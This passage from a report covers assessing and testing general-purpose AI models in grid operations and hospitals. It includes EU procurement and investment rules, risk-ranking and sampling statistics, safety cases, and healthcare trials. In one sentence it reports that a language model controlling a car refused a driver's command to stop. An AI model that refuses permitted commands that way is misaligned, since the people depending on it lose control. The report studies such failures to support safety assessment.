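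The trade objection is that public order may be a cover for protecting European industry. The EU has promised to open much of its public procurement to other members of a World Trade Organization agreement. The Commission relies on that agreement's exception for measures necessary to protect public order, which applies only if they aren't a disguised restriction on trade. Its case is weaker because the proposal also aims to increase the market share of European cloud companies by 2035. The proposal would require buyers of innovative cloud and AI systems to give some credit for contributions to the European industry, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120.

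Covington's lawyers add that public bodies may delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need, and that governments may classify similar activities differently. Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies, thinks the proposal is too weak. Its *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act CADA* (2026) calls for compulsory assessments and level 3 or 4 services in highly critical sectors.

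Most of these objections don't undermine the case for assessing each activity separately. A public hospital's emergency department needs more protection than its car park, and an operator can assess the two separately without accepting the Commission's view of foreign ownership.

### Public order in foreign investment law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), adopted two weeks after the cloud proposal, shows more clearly what governments may protect. It requires every member state to screen foreign investments in certain sensitive areas. A government may block an investment only if there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Examples in the recitals include risks to essential public services, the supply of essential products and the survival of the population. By that standard, a model that helps keep a region's electricity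 on could raise a question of public order, but one that drafts the grid company's job advertisements could not.

The regulation concerns who owns or influences a company. It covers investments that give a foreign investor a real say in a European business, including those made through a European subsidiary, but not purely financial holdings. A grid company that subscribes to an American model receives no investment, so the subscription is not screened. If a foreign investor bought the European supplier of the grid company's control-room assistant, a government might have to examine the purchase. The grid company would also have reason to review the assistant's entry in its inventory, since the new owner could replace the model or end the product.

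### What happened when agencies didn't rank the risks

The GAO's December 2024 review of American federal agencies' AI risk assessments covered 16 infrastructure sectors and one subsector. All 17 assessments identified uses of AI, and 16 fully identified ways to reduce risk. But only one estimated how likely any of the risks were, and none combined likelihood with the size of the harm to work out which risks were greatest. As a result, none fully matched safeguards to risks, and ten did not match them at all.

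The agencies' shortcomings were partly excusable because they had only 90 days and little historical data, and the Department of Homeland Security's template did not include likelihood. The department issued a better template in August 2024, but the GAO found that it still had gaps. The department agreed and promised further guidance by the end of March 2025.

On 20 January 2025, however, President Trump revoked the executive order that required the annual assessments, days before the second round was due. A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors, but not to assess AI separately. American operators therefore can't count on a federal ranking and will probably have to make their own.

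The GAO is right that a full risk assessment needs to consider both how likely a failure is and how much harm it would cause. But an operator rarely knows how likely a general-purpose model is to make an error before testing it on the operator's own work, and needs a ranking to decide what to test. A reasonable compromise is to rank uses by harm first, counting only failures that staff can describe step by step, and to revise the ranking once tests provide error rates.

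### A short ranking rule

Six facts about a use are enough for a first ranking. How bad a failure would be depends on how many people it would affect, which services depend on the task and how reversible the damage would be. Whether anyone could stop it depends on how soon harm would follow, what alternatives are available and how much authority the model has. The European criteria cover the people affected, dependent services and alternatives well. They cover speed and reversibility much less thoroughly, and the tests for services and technology companies omit the model's authority.

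For each use, the operator takes the worst believable failure and asks whether the harm would arrive before staff could notice the problem and switch to another way of working:

*time until harm < time to notice + time to switch*

Suppose a model sets the temperature in a cold store, and food spoils after six hours at the wrong setting. If staff check the temperature every eight hours and need another hour to take over, the food could be lost before they act. With the same model, a cheap alarm that detects the fault in ten minutes would let staff take over in time to save the food.

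The use then goes into one of three groups:

1. **Examine first:** the failure could kill or seriously injure someone, interrupt supply to many people or cause other grave damage that nobody can undo, and staff probably couldn't stop it in time.
2. **Examine next:** the harm could be equally grave but staff would probably have time to stop it, or the harm would be smaller but too quick to stop.
3. **Examine last:** the harm would be small and staff would have time to stop it.

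The more authority a model has, the longer an error may go unnoticed, because when a model acts alone, people may learn of an error only from its consequences. The operator should rely on human approval only with evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, such as a test in which they found errors that a colleague had planted. If any of the six facts is unknown, the use should go into the higher group until that fact is established.

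Many organisations would instead score each factor from 1 to 5 and add up the scores, but the totals can put uses in the wrong order. A use that scores 5 for both speed and irreversibility but 1 for the other four factors gets 14 points, while one that scores 3 for all six gets 18. The second use would rank higher, although only the first could kill someone within seconds.

### A letter-writing tool and a switching adviser

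Two imaginary products run on the same model. One drafts the letters that a hospital sends to family doctors when patients go home, and a hospital doctor signs each letter. The other advises engineers in a grid control room on which lines to disconnect or reconnect after a fault, and an engineer decides.

| Factor | Letter-writing tool | Switching adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | One patient per letter, though an error may recur in many letters | Possibly thousands of customers, and crews working on the lines |
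| Time until harm | Usually days | Seconds or minutes after switching |
| Reversibility | Correctable until the patient takes a wrong dose | Power usually returns, but an electrocution is permanent |
| Dependent services | Family doctors and pharmacies | Hospitals, railways, water pumps and telephone networks |
| Alternatives | Doctors write the letters, more slowly | Engineers use written procedures and conventional software, if they have kept in practice |
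| Authority | Drafts | Informs |

The adviser belongs in the first group. An engineer has to approve its suggestion, but after a major fault may have only minutes to do so while facing a screen full of alarms, and there may be no time to correct the switching afterwards. The letter tool belongs in the second group, because a wrong dose can kill but the hospital doctor, family doctor and pharmacist each have a chance to notice it. For both tools, wrong answers are worse than an outage, because staff could go back to the old method if the tool stopped, as long as they still remembered how.

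The second group still needs attention. If the hospital sends 200,000 letters a year and one draft in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, the letter tool produces 20 dangerous drafts a year. If the adviser makes 5,000 recommendations a year with the same error rate, it produces one dangerous recommendation every two years. Over a decade, the letter tool might do more harm, depending on how many errors people catch. The adviser still ranks first because a single mistake could affect thousands of people and several other services before anyone could learn from it.

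Small changes in use could reverse the order. If the hospital started sending letters without staff reading them first and copying their medication lists straight into prescribing software, the letter tool would move into the first group. If the grid company restricted the adviser to planning next week's maintenance, and a separate program checked every step against fixed safety rules, the adviser could move down to the second.

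## How much testing can show about a model with no fixed purpose

A grid company that ranks its switching adviser first must next find out how often the adviser is wrong. Engineers have spent decades estimating how often brakes, syringe pumps and reactor shutdown systems fail. Their methods still help with a general-purpose model, but they rest on several assumptions that the model doesn't meet.

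### How safety engineering normally works

Safety assessment starts with a specific use and place. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the main safeguard may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

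Engineers then list hazards, situations that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. They set a tolerable failure rate for each hazard and look for the faults that could cause it. They add safeguards, such as a second sensor, until no single fault can cause the hazard, and show by analysis and testing that the design stays within the tolerable failure rates.

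Safety standards permit a lower failure rate when a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 demands and SIL 4 means fewer than one in 10,000. Carmakers use ISO 26262, which *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) describes as the automotive derivative of IEC 61508. Its levels run from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous work.

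Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't work out its failure rate from records of worn parts. The standards instead require stricter working practices at higher safety levels. ISO 26262 requires 83 software methods, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). It is less clear what these practices achieve. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following a level's practices proves about the finished system.

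ISO 26262 also covers parts whose makers don't know which car the parts will go into, which it calls "safety elements out of context". The maker writes down its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker must establish that they hold. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) explains that if they don't, an impact analysis has to follow. McDermid and colleagues think this is difficult even for an electric motor, because the analysis has to cover every arrangement, such as a motor for each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle.

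All of this goes into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. For the switching adviser, the main claim might be that its advice doesn't make dangerous switching more likely. Supporting claims would cover how often the advice is wrong and how often engineers notice, each with test results that a regulator could challenge.

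### The assumptions that fail

An operator can still define its own use of a general-purpose model and list the hazards. The model itself is harder to assess. It resembles a "safety element out of context", a component developed without a specific end system in mind, but it generally comes without a list of engineering assumptions that a grid company could check.

A general-purpose model also has no specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) pointed out that machine learning conflicts with the assumption that engineers can fully specify what a component does, because a machine-learning component learns from incomplete examples. There also isn't always one right answer to test against. Two good doctors may write different letters about the same patient, so a tester first has to decide what counts as a failure. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction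 for AI Systems*, give this lack of a stable right answer as one reason traditional safety cases don't carry over to AI.

Tracing faults through the parts reveals little either. When a model invents a switching step, nothing inside it has broken, and nobody can yet read its weights and list the mistakes it will make. Engineers can load a crane with more than it will ever lift and infer that it will cope with less. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained that this reasoning fails even for ordinary software, because software fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under a measurable excess of stress.

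Developers freeze aircraft software after certification, but a hosted model can keep changing. Operators also usually can't look inside the model, although Thapa and colleagues observe that much research on AI security assumes they can. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from giving the model tasks and checking the results.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model has the same unknown probability *p* of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failing the next. The chance of passing *n* trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

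*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3/n*

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A model that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. The true failure rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish that.

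| Level in IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Passing the trials wouldn't be enough to reach the level, since the standard also covers how engineers design and build the system. One failure in 3,000 trials would make the result noticeably worse, supporting a limit of only about 1 in 630.

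If the provider replaces the model every 90 days, the operator must run about 33 trials a day to complete 3,000 before the replacement, which leaves no time to use the result. To finish in nine days and use the result for the other 81, the operator must run about 333 trials a day.

The switching adviser and the hospital's letter-writing tool would each need 30,000 trials without an error to support an error rate below 1 in 10,000. At 5,000 recommendations a year, the adviser would need six years of live use to reach that number. In 90 days it would make about 1,230 recommendations, which, if none were wrong, would support an error rate below about 1 in 410. At 200,000 letters a year, the hospital would have 30,000 in 55 days, but checking them would take doctors 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

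### Why benchmark scores support less

The 3/*n* rule also requires representative trials, drawn at random from the situations the model will face in use. Benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions, seldom meet either condition.

Question writers often start with a few scenarios and vary the details. Suppose a benchmark has 3,000 questions, with 30 variants of each of 100 scenarios. If the model always gets all the variants of a scenario right or all of them wrong, the benchmark provides only 100 independent trials, and a perfect score supports an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. Usually the variants agree only partly, so the right figure is somewhere in between. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case a correct answer may show only that the model has memorised it.

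Benchmark questions also tend to be complete and grammatical, whereas a control-room engineer types abbreviations, leaves out what everybody on the shift knows and attaches an outdated diagram. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that tests predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use, and that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. Good results at one hospital are therefore weak evidence that a model will work well even at a nearby one, which may have different patients, record systems and abbreviations.

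Even a random sample of real work can mislead, because the most dangerous situations are rare. If 1% of the adviser's work involves major faults, 3,000 random trials will include only about 30 of them. Even if the model handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate on major faults could plausibly be as high as 10%. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so random testing provides almost no evidence of how often the model would fail under attack.

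### What a new version does to earlier evidence

Strictly, the count goes back to zero when a provider retrains the model. Littlewood and Strigini considered the simpler case of fixing one bug. Because a bad fix can introduce a fault of any size, they concluded that the only way to become confident in the repaired software is to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. Retraining a model may change far more than one bug fix does.

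This may be too strict. If nine earlier versions all met the operator's requirement, the tenth probably will too. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar argument about development methods. Starting from no prior knowledge, *n* successes in *n* attempts support a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. For nine versions that is 10/11, which leaves about a 9% chance that the tenth falls short. A hospital could accept that risk for its newsletter, but a grid company shouldn't accept it for switching advice.

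A better approach is to save the trials and reuse them. An operator with 3,000 representative cases and checked answers can run a new version through them in hours. This works well when software can mark the answers, for example by checking whether the model picked the right procedure, but badly for letters, because someone has to read each new one. The cases also go out of date as the grid or hospital changes, so the operator should regularly add new ones. It should also keep some private, because a supplier that has seen the cases may tune its product to pass them.

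Changes by the operator, such as new instructions, are also a reason to rerun the tests, even if the model is the same. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, the documents it can search and the tools it can use. The car industry treats experience in service with similar caution. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) gives an example of an argument based on a part's record in use, and the example includes an analysis of what has changed. An operator of a hosted model often can't do that analysis and may not control when the model changes, so the change is also a supply problem.

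### The limits of testing ordinary software

Two papers from 1993 showed that testing can demonstrate far less reliability than the most critical software requires. Littlewood and Strigini's main example was the requirement for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

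They asked what someone with no other information should believe after software has run for *t₀* hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, testers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without one, which would take more than 100,000 years. Fixing faults along the way doesn't solve this problem, because the common faults appear early and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In test data from one command and control system, testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

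Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They also found that when separate teams write several versions of a program, showing that the versions fail independently would take just as impractical an amount of testing. The question of whether failures are independent also arises when one AI model checks another.

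Few uses of a general-purpose model need to be as reliable as flight controls, so Butler and Finelli's reasoning matters more here than their huge numbers. They also found that testing becomes feasible when a system receives inputs rarely and each test runs quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, their example needs 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million. Many uses of language models have similarly infrequent inputs and quick tests. But somebody must also decide whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli warned can take much longer than running the test. For the hospital's letters, this checking accounts for all 2,500 hours.

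In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic message still held. They rejected some readers' belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit, since what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so more of the remaining doubt was about the simulator and the method of marking answers. Some engineers they respected rejected failure probabilities for software altogether, because they thought estimating them wasted effort and tempted people to delude themselves. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. That seems right for general-purpose models too, since an operator that declines to estimate the error rate is still relying on it being low enough.

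### Ways to rely less on testing

One option is to design the system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safeguards had to provide any further reliability the system needed. *Design for Validation* similarly requires that a system's reliability not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

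**Restricting the task** is usually the cheapest step. If the switching adviser may only choose from 200 written procedures, it can still choose the wrong one, but it can't make up a dangerous sequence. Software can also grade the adviser's answers, which makes thousands of trials affordable. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) recommends confining a model to conditions where there is enough evidence that it works. Outside them, the model would only advise, or staff would log its output without acting on it.

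An operator can also **wrap the model in conventional software** that engineers have checked. If the model proposes an unsafe step once in 1,000 recommendations, and a rule-based checker misses one in 100 of those steps, an unsafe step gets through once in 100,000 recommendations. The checker's miss rate has to come from tests on the model's own mistakes, because the checker may miss the most plausible ones. This method suits limits that engineers can write as rules, such as a maximum dose, but is much less useful for noticing that a letter has left out why a patient came to hospital.

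**Testing by subgroup** deals with rare situations. The grid company can simulate 300 major faults instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample, and so lower the limit for major faults from 10% to 1%. This method needs more trials overall. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 separately for five kinds of situation takes 15,000 trials. The simulated faults also have to resemble real ones, which is hard to establish when real ones are rare.

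Monitoring a model in use tests it under the most realistic conditions. For high-stakes settings such as grid operations, the National Academies propose testing first in a simulator, then with the actual control equipment, and then in "shadow mode", where the model handles live data but nobody acts on its output. The operator sets the acceptance criteria in advance and requalifies the model after any change to the model, data, controller or operating conditions. The process is demanding, but setting the criteria in advance stops the operator from deciding that a result is good enough after seeing it.

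Monitoring counts only the failures that somebody notices. If reviewers catch half of the model's errors, 3,000 apparently clean trials support an upper limit on the error rate of 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. Testers can plant errors to estimate the share that reviewers catch, then divide 3/*n* by that share to correct the limit.

### Safety cases and standards for AI

The remaining option is to combine several kinds of evidence, as a safety case does. Littlewood and Strigini expected only a modest gain from this. In their analysis, clean tests and a developer's good record together justify somewhat more confidence than either alone.

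Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to produce templates for AI safety cases. Two of the ideas they discuss would help an operator. The first is a safety case linked to live measurements, so that a new model version triggers a review of the claims that depended on the old one. The second is a comparative claim, such as that the new way of working is no more dangerous than the old. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that because human surgeons fail fairly often, a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A hospital could argue this way about its letters if it measured how often its doctors make mistakes when they write letters themselves, but few organisations are likely to have that figure.

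*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how model providers have also taken up safety cases. McDermid and colleagues found that providers' safety frameworks mostly address the model's general capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Those questions are serious, but a hospital can't learn from the answers how often a letter will contain the wrong dose. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) instead takes a whole-system approach to both single-task and general-purpose AI.

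In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tried to build such an argument for a language model that turns a driver's spoken commands into control of the car. They divided the hazard of delayed steering into two causes, slow responses and behaviour that differs from what people intend, but couldn't complete the argument for either. When they tested four models on 30 commands, some responses took many seconds, and one model refused a command to stop. They offered the tests as evidence that such failures happen, not of how often, and they were right to, because even 30 commands without a failure would only have supported an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate.

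Standards have begun to cover machine learning, as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) does for cars. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI model, while the older ISO 26262 still applies to the conventional software around it. This division fits the approach of wrapping a model in checked software, since engineers can hold the wrapper to the established rules.

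Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) suggest that other industries could use ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim measure. It would help a grid company structure a safety argument, but would be less useful for a hosted model. The scope published by ISO (2024) excludes the development of AI elements that aren't part of the vehicle, which seems to include a model running in a provider's data centre. The document also doesn't cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. The company would still have to collect its own representative cases and repeat the trials when the model changed.

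## Test results from healthcare

Researchers have run more controlled studies of general-purpose models in healthcare than in any other essential service, largely because medicine already had a tradition of trials. Models now outscore doctors on some written tests, but people who use the models often benefit much less than those scores suggest.

### Models tested alone

The best models now get nearly all medical exam questions right, so newer benchmarks test the advice they give on realistic cases. OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of health conversations in which each reply is scored against criteria written by doctors. OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its later model o3. Both models are old, but GPT-4o's score still matters because the largest trials with patients and the public used that model.

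Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) followed this with HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks from clinical work. In about a third of the examples, doctors were trying to make the model fail. Doctors in the relevant specialties also answered every task, with web access and no time limit. According to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, these doctors scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which runs on GPT-5.4, scored 59. The highest score, from May 2026, was 62.7 for a system called MDIA.

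The score reflects how many of the criteria an answer meets, so 43.7 doesn't mean that the doctors were usually wrong. OpenAI created the benchmark, and an OpenAI model graded the doctors' answers. The gap between GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which uses the same model, is more useful to a hospital than the doctors' score. It suggests that a hospital should test the product it intends to use, not just the underlying model.

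Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured harmful advice directly. They built 100 cases from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each case had ten variants that changed some details but not the right advice. Three doctors independently rated a long list of possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An answer had potential for severe harm if it left out an action that all three considered vital, or recommended one that all three considered dangerous.

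In a revised version with tests up to June 2026, responses from 20 recent models and four clinical search tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, did best. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and consulting her oncologist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the dose, with extra medication and close monitoring.

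More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to notice because an incomplete answer can look complete. But Wu and colleagues also found that doing nothing for these patients could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any model. Even a mediocre model might help patients who would otherwise wait a long time for a specialist.

These percentages aren't rates of injury. The grading software was strict, and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Because the 1,100 tasks include variants of the same cases, they also amount to far fewer independent trials. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between versions at 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, a standard correction gives:

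*equivalent independent tasks = 1,100 / (1 + 10 × correlation)*

That is between about 116 and 183 tasks.

Automated grading also needs care. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges that gave medical answers overall scores hardly agreed (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and colleagues' grading software agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78 on a similar scale), but it had the easier task of checking whether an answer included a particular action. A hospital that wants software to grade thousands of answers should therefore give it a checklist rather than have it rate safety out of ten.

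### Members of the public using chatbots

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (University of Oxford, 2026) describes a randomised trial, led by the university, in which nearly 1,300 people in Britain were given medical scenarios. In one, a young man has a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used other sources, such as internet searches.

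*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. About 45% of users chose the right course of action, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. Users did no better than the control group on either measure.

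The participants were imagining their symptoms, and somebody in real pain may describe them differently. The models were also old by the time the results came out in February 2026. Hua and colleagues tested newer ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026, though only with scripted and simulated patients. Each scripted conversation began with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" from someone whose later messages pointed to a blood clot. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. After researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, none of the first replies included such advice. Even without the instruction, the models corrected 8 of 9 dangerous plans, such as going to sleep despite signs of a diabetic emergency. Four cases are too few to show how often newer models fail,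 but the results suggest that small changes to a product's instructions can help.

A study with real patients had more encouraging results. At a clinic in Boston, 98 people described their symptoms to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true stop rate could still be about 3%, by the 3/*n* rule. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

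### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a feverish baby whose fast heart rate triggered a yellow alert. The officer listened to the baby's heart, heard an unusual sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

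*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the notes instead, it put the reduction in treatment errors at 22%, which is a reason not to rely on AI graders alone. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government, so a more independent trial was desirable.

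In that trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and followed them for 14 days. Treatment failed, for example because symptoms didn't clear up, for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The paper was published on 26 June 2026 (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026).

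The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. NPR reports that this decrease wasn't statistically significant, but doesn't mention the unadjusted rate. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups saw different shares of each clinic's patients. Even so, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. One of the researchers told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

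The evidence that the tool improved decisions is stronger. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions in the trial to the tool.

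Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% clearly so. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. In these clinics, ignoring good advice was a much bigger problem than following bad advice.

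An earlier internal audit of 99 responses from a previous version of the tool found none unsafe. That result was compatible with an unsafe response rate of up to 3%, so the clearly unsafe alerts in the larger review are not surprising. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better than GPT-4o. They also point out that Penda already had regular audits and peer review, so it had less room to improve than a weaker clinic would.

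### Randomised trials with doctors

In three trials, doctors worked through written cases with and without a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the earliest, from 2024. The second is the ALLIANCE trial by Kremer and colleagues, which Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises. Wu and colleagues ran the third as part of the NOHARM study.

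| Trial | Doctors and task | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | 50 doctors; diagnosis | GPT-4 | 76% with the model, 74% without; no significant difference |
| ALLIANCE, 2026 | 82 doctors at seven hospitals; diagnosis of complex rheumatology cases | Prof. Valmed, a certified tool | Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the tool, and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary searches |
| NOHARM, April 2026 | 101 American doctors; plans for six cases each | GPT-5.4 | Better plans with the model than without AI, but worse than many AI systems working alone |

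The trial with the newest model found the clearest benefit, but perhaps not because the model was newer. The trial's graders gave credit for complete plans, which a model can greatly help with by listing many sensible actions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' work on patient-care tasks, so the kind of task seems to matter.

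ALLIANCE found a different benefit, which was speed. Doctors with the AI tool took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for doctors without it. They could spend the time saved on patients, so Yesil Science seems too harsh in arguing that faster decisions with the same accuracy only speed up mistakes. However, ALLIANCE also found signs of overconfidence and over-reliance.

The evidence is stronger for AI built for a single task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which AI support for reading breast scans raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.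 A doctor can check a highlighted spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis or treatment plan may mean redoing much of the work. This difference probably explains some of the gap in results.

### Why a good model can help so little

A model working alone on a benchmark receives all the relevant facts, and the grader reads the whole answer. In use, somebody has to supply the facts and then recognise and follow the right advice. As a rough approximation:

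*share helped = share who supply the key facts × share of right answers × share who act on them*

Suppose 60% of users supply the key facts, the model is then right 95% of the time, and 60% of the users who get a right answer act on it. Then 34% of users get a good result (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60), about the same as in the Oxford trial. The two 60% figures are invented, and the formula leaves out people who would have worked out the answer themselves. But it shows where improvement would help most. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would increase the share to only 36%, while getting 80% of users to supply the key facts would increase it to 46%.

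The trials found problems both in what people told the chatbots and in how they used the replies. In the Oxford study, people often didn't know which facts mattered, and replies mixed good advice with bad. Doctors in the NOHARM trial who used the chatbot exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case and left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Plans that combined the doctors' own decisions with everything the model recommended would have scored higher than either alone, evidently because the doctors and the model missed different things.

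A tool's usefulness also depends on when it runs, how much effort it takes to use and how many alerts it produces, none of which a benchmark score measures. Clinicians had to click a button to use Penda's first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically. Developers first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. When the tool produced too many red alerts, clinicians began to ignore them.

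### Whether clinicians catch errors

Researchers test whether doctors notice wrong advice by planting errors in it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in AI assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did. The ratings wouldn't flag an error if the other models made the same mistake.

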